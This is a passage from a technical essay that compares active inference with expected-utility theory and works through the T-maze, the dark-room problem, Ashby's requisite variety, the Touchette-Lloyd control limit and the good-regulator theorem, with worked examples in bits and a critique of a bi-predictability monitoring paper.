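G(π) = −E[log₂ P̃(o)] − I(S;O|π)

A plan scores well (G is low) if it leads to preferred observations and is expected to reveal a lot about the hidden state. Because I(S;O) = H(O) − H(O|S), the same quantity can take another form:

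G(π) = D(q(o|π)‖P̃(o)) + H(O|S,π)

The divergence, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The conditional entropy, called ambiguity, is high when observations don't reliably indicate the state. The two forms are equal here because the preferences concern observations. In versions where the preferences concern hidden states instead, the equivalence needs extra assumptions. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) also includes information gained about the model's parameters, such as the layout of a building.

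### The T-maze

The standard test of expected free energy is a T-shaped maze. One upper arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. A cue in the lower arm shows where the cheese is. The agent has two moves, and if it enters an upper arm it has to stay there. Suppose each move spent with the cheese is worth 1, each move with the shock −1, and a visit to the cue 0.

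To turn these rewards into preferences, give each observation a weight of 2 to the power of its reward. After dividing by the total, P̃ is 4/9 for the cheese, 1/9 for the shock and 2/9 for each of the cue's two readings. Looking only one move ahead, the scores in bits are:

| First move | Preference term | Information gain | G | Risk | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue | 2.17 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 |
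| Guess an arm | 2.17 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Guess an arm, 90% reliable | 2.17 | 0.53 | 1.64 | 1.17 | 0.47 |

*Active Inference* (2026) limits its agent to one move of foresight and says the agent chooses the cue because it yields 1 bit of information. But guessing an arm also yields 1 bit, since an agent that gets a shock in the left arm learns that the cheese was on the right. With these payoffs, the cue and the guess tie. Something else has to break the tie, such as a shock that is worse than the cheese is good, or unreliable arms. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (2023) includes a probability that the correct arm gives the reward. In the last row of the table, the correct arm contains cheese 90% of the time and the wrong arm 10%. Entering an arm then reveals only 0.53 bits about which one is correct, so the agent chooses the cue.

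If the agent plans two moves ahead, visiting the cue first scores better even if the arms are reliable. The agent then goes to the cheese, for a total of 1.17 + 1.17 = 2.34 bits. If it guesses instead, it learns nothing new from its second move and gets the cheese only half the time, for a total of 1.17 + 2.17 = 3.34 bits. Both plans gain 1 bit of information in total, so the difference comes entirely from the preference term.

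An expected-utility maximizer also visits the cue first if it plans over beliefs, working out what it would do after each thing it might learn. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) calculates an expected reward of 0 for guessing and 1 for visiting the cue first. The cue's value of information is therefore 1, and the maximizer needs no bonus for curiosity.

Some work on active inference describes purely goal-directed agents differently. According to *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021), such an agent would go straight to an arm. Kuhn discusses another study in which the expected-utility agent did badly, supposedly because it was indifferent to the cue, and calls this explanation "reductive". An agent that commits to both moves in advance is indeed indifferent to the cue, because the form of its plan doesn't let the second move depend on what the cue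 shows. "Cue, then left" therefore finds the cheese half the time, as guessing does. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) makes planning harder by allowing moves only between neighboring locations, so the agent has to look further ahead to benefit from the cue.

*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) simulates T-maze agents that follow every plausible path through their future beliefs. It compares them with simpler agents that minimize expected free energy, and those simpler agents with ones that place no value on information. Neither comparison includes an agent that plans over beliefs to maximize expected utility. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), the stakes are $1,000 and people most often choose the cue first, which is consistent with either minimizing expected free energy or planning over beliefs to maximize expected utility.

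The accounts do lead to different choices when information has no use. Suppose the agent already knows that the cheese is on the left, and the lower arm has a panel showing one of four equally likely weather forecasts. Reading the panel provides 2 bits of information and no reward, while eating the cheese adds 1 bit to the preference term and provides no information. If both agents look one move ahead, the one that minimizes expected free energy reads the forecast, and the expected-utility maximizer eats the cheese. If we triple every reward before converting it into a preference, both eat the cheese.

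### Attitudes to risk

Kuhn also examines a maze in which the agent can leave a wrong arm and correct its mistake. Over two moves, guessing earns 2 or 0 with equal probability, and visiting the cue first earns 1. An agent that maximizes average reward is indifferent between them, which defenders of active inference had counted against expected utility. But an agent can value extra money or cheese less the more it already has. If its utility is the square root of the total reward, guessing is worth 0.71 on average and visiting the cue is worth 1, so it visits the cue.

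Kuhn's next example reverses the criticism. A paraglider can try to climb a mountain 1 km high with a 60% chance of success, or one 1.5 km high with a 40% chance. Failure earns nothing. If preferences are based on height, the two options have equal expected free energy, because the average height is 0.6 km for both and their outcomes are equally uncertain. A climber whose utility is the square root of height prefers the lower mountain, which has an expected utility of 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the higher one. Active inference would give the same ranking if its preferences were based on the square root of height, but we would first have to choose a utility function.

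### The dark room

Critics of surprise-minimizing theories raise the dark-room problem. Nothing unexpected happens in a dark, silent room, so an agent that minimizes surprise should find one and stay there, but animals don't. According to *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020), the free-energy principle holds that a system stays far from equilibrium by keeping a low-entropy distribution over the states it occupies. Until it starved, an animal that never left the dark room would have a distribution with almost no entropy.

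On the sorting line, a chute above the shredder is a dark room, because an observer who knows about it is never surprised.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model, and an animal's model describes a creature that is fed, warm and moving about. Under that model, sitting hungry in the dark is very surprising. We can apply this to the parcels by keeping the bins' earlier utilities, from 0 for the shredder to 7 for bin 8, and making the preference probability P̃ proportional to 2 to the power of the utility. Bin 8 then has a probability of 128/255 and the shredder 1/255.

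| Arrangement | Expected utility | Preference term | Outcome entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chute above the shredder | 0 | 7.99 bits | 0 bits | 7.99 bits |
| Parcels scatter | 3.5 | 4.49 bits | 3 bits | 1.49 bits |
| Chute above bin 8 | 7 | 0.99 bits | 0 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Router matches P̃ | 6.03 | 1.96 bits | 1.96 bits | 0 bits |

The reply succeeds, because the chute above the shredder now has the worst score. Information gain would also give an agent a reason to leave a dark room, but only while it had something left to learn. If the agent already knew what it would find everywhere and had no preferences among observations, every place, including the dark room, would have the same expected free energy.

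But the reply also reintroduces utility, because anyone who specifies P̃ has specified a utility function, u(o) = log₂ P̃(o) plus a constant. Doubling an observation's preference probability adds 1 to its utility. In every row of the table, expected utility and the preference term add up to 7.99, so they rank the arrangements identically.

Someone could try to avoid this by taking P̃ from how often creatures of a given kind occupy each state. This would replace judgments about what is good with observations, but it would also imply that an animal that is hungry for most of its life prefers to be hungry. Poth and colleagues say more openly that the active-inference view starts by assuming that organisms have goals such as staying alive and reproducing.

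Expected free energy still differs from expected utility because it subtracts the information gain. When anyone can see which bin a parcel has landed in, ambiguity is zero and G equals the risk. A router that sends parcels to bins in the proportions of P̃ therefore gets the best score in the table, although only half of its parcels reach bin 8. The router creates 1.96 bits of uncertainty by randomizing, and the formula subtracts the same 1.96 bits as information gained when the parcels land. A chute above bin 8 serves the customers better but scores worse. Minimizing expected free energy can thus mean raising outcome entropy here, although people often describe the theory as one in which agents reduce uncertainty.

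Making P̃ proportional to 2^(βu) controls this effect. With β = 5, a router that matched its preferences would send 97% of parcels to bin 8. Someone has to choose β, which sets how many bits one unit of utility is worth.

Kuhn gives β a meaning by starting from a utility maximizer with limited capacity to deliberate. The agent begins with a default distribution P and can move only K bits away from it, measured by KL divergence. Its best distribution is

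P*(s) = P(s) e^(βU(s)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a looser limit on deliberation allows a higher β. If we treat P* as the preference distribution, the agent makes the same choices as active inference when it can see the whole state. When parts of the state are hidden, the two objectives differ slightly. Kuhn presents this as a bridge between the theories, and it doesn't support the claim that expected utility is merely a special case of active inference.

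### Where expected free energy comes from

Proponents often argue that minimizing free energy itself requires agents to seek information. They reason that all living systems minimize free energy, so an agent must expect to choose plans that will minimize it. An agent that expected otherwise would choose plans that raise its free energy, which contradicts the premise. They conclude that the agent must choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

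Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object to the last step. They extend variational free energy to the future in the most direct way, by keeping its terms and averaging over the observations a plan might produce. They call the result the free energy of the future (FEF), and compare it with expected free energy (EFE):

FEF(π) = E[log₂ q(s|o) − log₂ p̃(o,s)]

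EFE(π) = E[log₂ q(s|π) − log₂ p̃(o,s)]

FEF uses the agent's belief after the observation, and EFE uses its belief before it. Subtracting gives

FEF(π) − EFE(π) = E[log₂ (q(s|o)/q(s|π))]

which is the expected information gain. For the visit to the cue in the T-maze, FEF is 2.17 bits and EFE is 1.17. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the bonus for information is there "by construction" and doesn't follow from minimizing free energy.

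FEF also keeps a property that made variational free energy useful. It is never below the expected surprise under the agent's preferences, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on surprise. EFE is usually below the expected surprise, and a plan that gathers more information moves it further below. In the discrete-step setting that Millidge and colleagues use, EFE is an upper bound only if the agent's error in updating its beliefs is larger than its information gain. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), however, states that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a future state. It uses a continuous-time theory of systems that settle into a steady state, and Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may look different there.

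Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that FEF discourages exploration, since it can penalize information gain. Whether it does depends on how preferences enter the model. If they apply only to observations, as in the T-maze, and the agent updates correctly, FEF is just the preference term, with no penalty or bonus for information gain. If preferences change how likely each observation is in a given state, FEF penalizes information gain. In both cases, a bonus for information gain needs a justification other than FEF.

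Their own proposal is the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires:

FEEF(π) = D(q(o,s|π)‖p̃(o,s))

FEEF includes the same information gain as EFE. It also reduces to variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so a single quantity can serve for both perception and planning. But FEEF equals EFE minus the ambiguity, which changes some choices. In the T-maze with 90% reliable arms, FEEF is 1.17 bits for both the cue and an arm, so an agent looking one move ahead would no longer favor the cue.

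### Planning as inference

Planning as inference treats actions as unknown quantities. The agent assumes a good outcome and infers which actions probably led to it. In the simplest version, it multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a weight that grows with the reward, then computes the probabilities of the actions from the results.

This can go wrong when a plan has several steps. Suppose an operator first sends a parcel down one of two branches and then pulls one of 16 levers. On branch P, one lever sends the parcel to bin 8 and the other 15 send it to the shredder. On branch Q, every lever sends it to bin 5. Each outcome is weighted by 2 to the power of its utility, which gives bin 8 a weight of 128, bin 5 a weight of 16 and the shredder a weight of 1. The average weight is 8.9 on P and 16 on Q, so ordinary inference gives Q a probability of 64%. This calculation treats the operator's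 later choice of lever as random, but on P he can choose the lever that leads to bin 8.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, analyze a correction due to Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. It replaces the entropy of the whole trajectory with a planning entropy that leaves out the uncertainty about actions:

H(s₀) + Σ H(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ)

The whole trajectory includes the actions, so by the chain rule its entropy is

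H(trajectory) = H(s₀) + Σ [H(aₜ|sₜ₋₁) + H(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ)]

Planning entropy is therefore the trajectory entropy minus Σ H(aₜ|sₜ₋₁). If an agent pulls one of four levers at random and each lever scatters parcels evenly over two bins, the trajectory entropy is 3 bits and the planning entropy is 1 bit. Variational free energy subtracts the trajectory entropy, so using planning entropy instead adds a correction:

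F + Σ H(aₜ|sₜ₋₁)

The correction penalizes the agent for leaving its actions undecided, much as a penalty on control entropy would. On branch P, the operator now counts the best lever at its full weight of 128 instead of averaging over all 16 levers, and he chooses P.

Nuijten and colleagues describe the corrected objective as maximizing expected reward. This holds if the agent's beliefs about the results of its actions stay tied to the real probabilities. Otherwise, as their appendix shows, the method maximizes a quantity that depends on a scale λ:

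(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)]

This can still favor a gamble, depending on the attitude to risk the designer sets by choosing λ. Using base 2 and λ = 1, a lever that scatters parcels over all eight bins scores 4.99 and a lever that always delivers to bin 5 scores 4, although the scattering lever has the lower expected utility (3.5 versus 4). When λ = 0.1, the scattering lever scores 3.68, below the reliable lever's 4.

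The planning correction doesn't make an agent seek information. Nuijten and colleagues show that planning with expected free energy requires further terms, which they derive by rewriting an earlier method that added special prior probabilities to the model. With θ for unknown features of the environment, such as its layout, they minimize

F + Σ [H(aₜ|sₜ₋₁) + 2H(oₜ|sₜ,θ) − H(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ) − H(oₜ|sₜ)]

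The terms are easier to understand after regrouping.

| Term | Effect on the choice of plan |
|---|---|
| + H(aₜ∣sₜ₋₁) | Penalizes undecided actions |
| + H(oₜ∣sₜ,θ) | Penalizes ambiguous observations |
| − [H(oₜ∣sₜ) − H(oₜ∣sₜ,θ)] | Rewards novelty, the expected information about θ |
| − H(sₜ∣sₜ₋₁,aₜ) | Rewards actions with varied results |

They tested these terms in three grid worlds, with 1,000 runs of each method. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes and can switch on a scanner that makes all its later observations more reliable. In RockSample, it can check whether each of three rocks is good or bad, collect rocks, or leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan makes its hints about nearby dangers clearer for one step.

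| Terms included | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Undecided actions | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Undecided actions and varied results | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| All four | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

An earlier method without the novelty term did about as well as the full method in Frozen Lake (95.6%), where scanning also reduces ambiguity. It did no better than the simple planner in Wumpus World (5.0%). In RockSample, it went straight to the exit, while the full method checked the rocks and collected 98.7% of the good ones. The novelty term therefore matters most when a sensor's only benefit is information about the layout.

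The experiments don't show that utility maximizers need the novelty term, because the agents plan with policies that choose each action from the current state alone, not from what they will have learned. Such a policy can't express "check the rock, and collect it only if it is good". Nuijten and colleagues write that a check has no value without the novelty term, which is true of these policies but not of an expected-utility maximizer that plans over beliefs. Suppose a good rock is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, the two are equally likely, and a check is always right. Collecting a rock without checking is worth 0 on average, and checking first is worth 5. The maximizer would therefore check if doing so lowered its utility by less than 5.

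Planning over beliefs can take far more computation. If each of ten checks has two possible results, the agent has to prepare for 1,024 sequences of results, even before it considers different actions. A bonus for information lets the agent explore without working through them all. The bonus can also lead it to waste effort, because it rewards checking a rock that the agent could never reach in time to collect.

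## Measuring how far an agent narrows outcomes

Expected free energy and expected utility score a plan before the agent carries it out. Afterwards, we can measure how much the entropy of the outcomes (how widely they scatter) has fallen since before the agent acted. Researchers in control theory and cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and animals) have worked out how large this fall can be for an agent with a given amount of information.

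### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a good regulator as one that stops disturbances from affecting the things that matter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). If an automatic pilot works well, the passengers can't tell from the plane's motion whether it is windy outside. Ashby compared a tortoise's shell, which blocks blows without any information about them, with a fencer who wears no armor and has to watch his opponent closely enough to parry each thrust.

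His law of requisite variety applies to the fencer's kind of defense. Suppose each parcel sets off on one of eight courses, which lead to eight different bins. An operator sees the course and sets a lever. Each lever position moves every parcel a fixed number of bins to the right, starting again at bin 1 after bin 8. With eight positions, he can bring every parcel to bin 8. With only two, the parcels must end up in at least four bins, because he has to use one of the positions for at least four courses, and no position sends two courses to the same bin. In general, if no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, then

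number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

In Ashby's example, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. The eight courses amount to 3 bits of variety and the two lever positions to 1 bit, so at least 2 bits remain. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) connected the law to Shannon's theorem limiting how much noise an extra channel carrying corrections can remove.

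The slogan of the law of requisite variety is "only variety can destroy variety". *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, argues that variety can also fall by itself. It gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment, even though it can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements.

This is a good objection to the slogan but not to the law, because Ashby deliberately left out responses that give the same outcome for several disturbances. A chute above bin 8 is one such response, since it brings all eight courses to one bin. If a response can bring up to k courses to the same bin, the minimum number of outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number of responses. For the chute, this is 8/(8 × 1) = 1. The bacterium also benefits from acting repeatedly, just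 as an operator who can send a parcel only left or right can steer it to any of eight bins if it passes three junctions.

### Intelligence as selection

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Producing answers is easy. A child doodling with 50 symbols might write a true equation 13 symbols long, which takes about 73 binary digits to encode. Ashby calculated that if we read each molecule's turn to the left or right as a digit, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimeter of air produce that sequence more than 100,000 times a second. The child becomes a mathematician by no longer writing the false equations. Ashby therefore measured intelligence by the "power of appropriate selection".

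The number of bits in a selection depends on the alternatives. In another of Ashby's examples, a man who needs a plumber knows of two and chooses Green, which is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. By this count she has done far more selecting than he has, even though they selected the same plumber and looking up a number is routine work.

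Ashby used the same difference to argue that a machine can select more than its designer did. He had built the Homeostat, which had four connected units with a needle on each. Whenever the needles were not stable at their central positions, the machine tried another of about 300,000 randomly generated settings. Picking one particular setting would be an 18.2-bit selection. Ashby had specified only the test that a setting had to pass, and he hadn't foreseen which settings would pass it.

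He also wrote, in *What is an intelligent machine?*, that both people and machines can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. The Homeostat gets its information from its trials, since each one shows whether a setting keeps the needles stable.

### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit in bits that covers both the tortoise and the fencer. Call a policy blind if its action doesn't depend on the state of the world, and sighted if it does. (Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control.) Let X be the state before the agent acts, A the action and X′ the state afterwards. The mutual information I(X;A) measures how much the agent's action depends on the state, and is zero for a blind policy. The theorem is

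H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;A)

where B is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove this by treating a sighted agent as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions on which the agent chose a particular action a. The states on those occasions have their own distribution, p(x|a), and the agent did the same thing every time, as a blind agent would. So the entropy on those occasions fell by at most B:

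H(X′|A=a) ≥ H(X|A=a) − B

Averaging over the actions gives

H(X′|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B

Knowing the action can't raise the entropy on average, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|A), and therefore

H(X′) ≥ H(X|A) − B

Subtracting each side from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information I(X;A).

The simplest case is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, which an agent can either flip or leave alone. A blind agent can't reduce the switch's 1 bit of entropy, because flipping it every time only exchanges the two positions. B is therefore zero. An agent that can see the switch flips it whenever it is at 1, so the switch always ends up at 0. This agent uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy, which is the most the theorem allows.

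An agent can also make the outcome less certain despite having information. Suppose its sensor misreads the switch's position 10% of the time, and the agent flips the switch whenever the sensor reads 1. The switch then ends up at 1 exactly when the sensor is wrong, so the final entropy is 0.47 bits wherever the switch started. If the two starting positions were equally likely, the agent removes 0.53 bits, which equals the information its actions carry about the starting position. But if the switch started at 0 in 95% of cases, the agent raises the entropy from 0.29 bits to 0.47, although its actions carry 0.12 bits of information about the starting position.

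In another of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, a controller moves a system toward a target by the distance its sensor reports. Suppose the system's position and the sensor's error both follow bell curves with the same variance. Correcting by the full distance replaces the original spread with an equal spread caused by the sensor's errors, so the entropy doesn't change, even though the sensor supplies 0.5 bits of information about the position. Correcting by half the distance reduces the entropy by the full 0.5 bits.

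### Why the blind term covers every starting distribution

In their 2000 abstract, Touchette and Lloyd explain the theorem by saying that each bit of information can remove at most one bit of entropy more than is attainable without it. This is false if "attainable without it" means what the best blind policy achieves on the actual system, as readers could easily assume.

Suppose the operator has a lever with two positions. "Left" sends parcels heading for bins 1 to 4 into bin 8, and sends those heading for bins 5 to 8 into bins 1 to 4, with a different bin for each original destination. "Right" sends parcels heading for bins 5 to 8 into bin 8 and leaves the others alone. If the operator can't see the parcels, half of them reach bin 8 and the rest are spread evenly over bins 1 to 4, whichever position he chooses. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 2. If he has a sensor that detects which half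 of the row each parcel is heading for, that one bit of information lets him send every parcel to bin 8, which removes the remaining 2 bits of entropy.

The theorem still holds, because B is 2 bits. If every parcel were heading for one of bins 1 to 4, with equal probability, "left" would remove 2 bits without any sensor. With the sensor, the operator always knows which half of the bins a parcel is heading for, so he is always in this kind of situation. The theorem allows a fall of 2 + 1 = 3 bits, and he achieves all of it.

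An observer can rearrange the theorem to infer how much an agent must know. The information in its actions is at least the fall in entropy minus B. In each of the following cases, every parcel ends up in bin 8 and the entropy falls by 3 bits.

| Machinery | B | Least information the agent must use |
|---|---|---|
| Chute above bin 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| "Left" and "right" lever | 2 bits | 1 bit |
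| Lever with eight positions that only shift parcels along | 0 bits | 3 bits |

An observer therefore can't tell from the fall in entropy alone whether an agent knows anything. To find B, the observer has to work out what the available actions would do from every starting distribution. This is straightforward for a lever but hard for a robot in an ordinary room.

B can also be negative. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow, so uncertainty increases at every step. If every available action doubles the width of the interval in which the system might be, an agent needs 1 bit of information per step just to keep the entropy from rising. Touchette and Lloyd derive this kind of requirement for the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaos. Even when an agent controls such a system successfully, and constantly uses information to do so, the entropy may not fall from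 one step to the next. To see the agent's contribution, we would have to compare the controlled system with the same system left alone.

Touchette and Lloyd also distinguish observation, which lowers only the uncertainty of a forecast, from control, which lowers the entropy of the outcome. I(X;A) measures only information that affects the agent's action, so it is zero if the operator sees every parcel's course but never moves the lever.

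### The five-bit game

In the next example, information helps the agent little until it has nearly all of it. A computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely, and a player enters her own string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

If she sees none of the digits, her best choice is any string except 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, and each of the other 30 possible outputs appears in one case. Its entropy is

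2/32 × log₂ 16 + 30/32 × log₂ 32 ≈ 4.94 bits

If she sees the first k digits, she copies them and fills in the rest with 1s. For k below 5, this turns 2ᵏ of the 32 strings into 00000. If she sees all five digits, she matches every string, so the output never varies.

B is 1 bit in this game because entering a string can at most merge it with 00000. If those were the only two possible strings and they were equally likely, merging them would remove 1 bit of uncertainty. The theorem therefore limits the total fall to 1 + k bits.

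| Digits seen | Output entropy | Removed by the latest digit | Total removed | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 bits | – | 0.06 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 4.85 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.15 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 4.64 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.36 bits | 3 bits |
| 3 | 4.11 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.89 bits | 4 bits |
| 4 | 2.83 bits | 1.28 bits | 2.17 bits | 5 bits |
| 5 | 0 bits | 2.83 bits | 5 bits | 6 bits |

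Seeing the last digit lets the player remove another 2.83 bits, although the digit supplies only 1 bit of information. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agency, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible. If optimization means lowering entropy, the theorem limits what all the observations can achieve together but sets no fixed limit on each additional one. A new observation can add up to the difference between the total limit and what the agent has already achieved. With four digits seen, the player has removed 2.17 bits and the limit for five digits is 6, so the fifth could add up to 3.83. If the game had 100 digits, seeing the last one would let the player remove about 50 more bits.

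The result is the same whichever digit the player sees last. If we measured each digit's contribution by taking away only that digit, each would seem to be worth 2.83 bits, and the five would add up to 14.1 bits, although the output had only 5 bits to lose. If we instead showed a single digit to a player who had seen none, it would seem to be worth only 0.09 bits.

Seeing every digit doesn't guarantee success either. If the player always entered the opposite of the computer's string, her action would carry the full 5 bits of information, but she would never match it, and the output would still have all 5 bits of entropy.

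### What success reveals about knowledge

An observer can use the Touchette-Lloyd theorem to infer how much an agent's actions depend on the current state. It would be more useful to know whether a successful agent must have a model of the world, meaning something it could use to predict the results of its actions.

Roger Conant and Ashby seemed to answer this in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setup, a regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The best regulators minimize the entropy of the outcomes. If a regulator sometimes produces a common outcome and sometimes a rarer one in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing the common one in that state. The best regulators therefore produce a single outcome in each state, and the simplest of them also use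 a single response.

By "model", Conant and Ashby mean only a rule that assigns a response to each state. The operator with the eight-position lever has a model in this sense if he looks up each course on a printed list, even if he has no idea how the lever works. A fixed chute also qualifies, because giving the same response in every state is a rule. The setup lets the regulator respond directly to the state, so it never has to remember, infer or predict anything. The theorem is correct, but the paper's title suggests a stronger result.

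Later researchers have sought stronger conclusions by placing stronger requirements on the agent. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Richens and colleagues about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. An outsider who knows that such an agent performs well can use its choices to work out an approximate description of the environment, including the probability that each action leads to each state.

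An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a lever sends parcels to bin 8 with a probability that the examiner doesn't know. Before 100 pulls, the examiner tells the agent to bet on either "at least 60 in bin 8" or "fewer than 60". A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. The examiner repeats the test with other thresholds, and the threshold at which the agent switches its bet is close to the lever's success rate in percent.

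This result requires an agent that accepts many different goals, expressed in a formal language for sequences of events. Harwood and colleagues find this class of goals unnatural, and ask what we can learn from an agent that pursues only one. They consider an environment with n states and m actions. The agent always sees the current state, and its policy is a fixed table with one action for each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. They prove that learning which policy is optimal provides an observer with exactly

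I(environment; optimal policy) = n log₂ m bits

With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, and the observer gains 3 bits.

The proof relies on symmetry. The observer initially treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. Swapping the effects of the two actions in one state of an environment changes the best policy only in that state, where it now takes the other action. A series of such swaps can turn any policy into any other, so each of the eight is best in an equal share of the environments. Ties between policies take up a negligible share. Learning which policy is best therefore leaves the observer with one eighth of the original possibilities, which reduces uncertainty by log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

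The 3 bits are a small part of the information about the environment. An environment of this size has six combinations of state and action, each with its own probabilities for the three possible next states. Describing all of these to the nearest percent would take about 74 bits. The optimal policy specifies only which action is better in each state, not how much better it is or what either action does.

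The figure also depends on how much the observer already knows. Harwood and colleagues show that the starting probabilities needn't be uniform, but they must stay the same when the actions are relabeled. An observer of a real machine often knows more than this symmetry allows. If he is already 90% sure in each state that the first action is better, and the three states are independent, he learns only about 1.41 bits from the optimal policy.

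These bits measure something different from I(X;A) in the Touchette-Lloyd theorem. Suppose the best policy is to take the first action in every state. The action never depends on the state, so I(X;A) is zero, yet an observer who learns that this policy is optimal still gains 3 bits about the environment. If someone chose the policy by tossing coins and happened to get the best one, an observer who learned that it was optimal would gain the same 3 bits, although nobody had used any knowledge of the environment to choose it. So the theorem limits what an outsider can infer from an optimal policy, but it doesn't show that the agent has a model it could use for anything else.

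Another problem with using n log₂ m to measure intelligence is that it is the same for every reward that isn't constant across the states. It therefore can't rank optimal policies for environments of the same size. A policy that is optimal for filling bin 8 gets as many bits as one that is optimal for filling the shredder. The proof also doesn't cover policies that are random, use memory, see only part of the state or are slightly suboptimal. Harwood and colleagues leave those cases, which include most agents that people build, to future work.

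### Bi-predictability

Hafez and colleagues measure how closely outcomes depend on what the agent observed and did, rather than how much outcomes narrow. Their measure, bi-predictability, is the ratio I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)] from the background section. It settled at about 0.33 for trained agents controlling a simulated runner.

That value may be a poor measure of what training achieved. The formula gives 1/3 whenever the three entropies are equal and the state and action together determine the next state. If an agent reads each parcel's course and then sets the eight-position lever at random, S, A and S′ each have 3 bits of entropy, and S and A together determine the bin. Bi-predictability is then 3/9, or 0.33, even though the parcels still scatter over all eight bins. An agent that uses the lever to bring every parcel to bin 8 scores zero, though Ashby would call it a perfect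 regulator.

The conditions that Hafez and colleagues set for agency give a similar result. An agent's state must not completely determine its action, its action must affect the next state in ways its state alone doesn't predict, and uncertainty about the next state given the state and action must differ from uncertainty about the state and action given the next state. The agent that sets the lever at random meets all three conditions. The agent that brings every parcel to bin 8 fails the first, because the course determines its action. A double pendulum, which takes no actions, had a bi-predictability of about 0.47 in their simulations, higher than the trained runner's.

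If the quantity is used only as an alarm, it need not matter whether its values are high or low, because a change from its usual level can still indicate a fault. In 168 trials, Hafez and colleagues' alarm caught 89.3% of disturbances, compared with 44.0% for an alarm based on reward. Its median delay was also shorter, at 42 measurement windows instead of 184.

But the comparison favors the new alarm, which goes off if any of four quantities moves more than three standard deviations from its normal average, while the reward alarm uses only one quantity. About 700 windows follow each disturbance, so every quantity has many chances to cross its threshold by accident. Hafez and colleagues don't report how often either alarm goes off when nothing is wrong. If each of four independent quantities crossed its threshold in one undisturbed run out of five, the combined alarm would go off in 59% of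 those runs. The researchers also say they excluded five of the 21 trained agents from the detection analysis because those agents' normal performance was unstable, but 168 trials is eight disturbances for each of the 21. A buyer would need the false-alarm rate and a clear count of the trials before relying on the 89.3%.

They also tested the measure on conversations between language models. It correlated significantly with text similarity in 29 of 34 conditions, but with another model's ratings of answer quality in only 15. This suggests that the measure detects changes in a conversation's form more reliably than changes in its quality.

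Three of the five authors work at a company, Semarx Research, and the paper proposes a monitor that runs alongside an AI system and tracks bi-predictability. They conclude that current AI lacks intelligence because they define intelligence as requiring systems to monitor and adjust themselves in this way. Someone who defines intelligence by performance across many tasks could accept all their measurements and still reject that conclusion. The monitor isn't yet a complete remedy even by the authors' standard, because they haven't tested the parts that would adjust the system's observations and actions.

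### The chute above the shredder

A chute above the shredder lowers the entropy of the landing bin from 3 bits to 0, just as a chute above bin 8 does. In his account of regulation, Ashby required a good thermostat to keep the temperature within narrow limits and also at the desired level. The chute above the shredder meets the first requirement and fails the second, but outcome counts and entropy measure only the first. Touchette and Lloyd likewise acknowledge that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy", although they regard the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite.

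Whether a successful agent must reduce entropy at all depends on which quantity we record. Suppose each parcel is addressed to one of eight bins, with all addresses equally common. A perfect sorter leaves the landing bin with 3 bits of entropy, the same as if parcels landed at random. If we instead record how many bins each parcel lands from its address, the perfect sorter reduces the entropy of that number to zero. But so does a sorter that always puts parcels one bin too far to the right.

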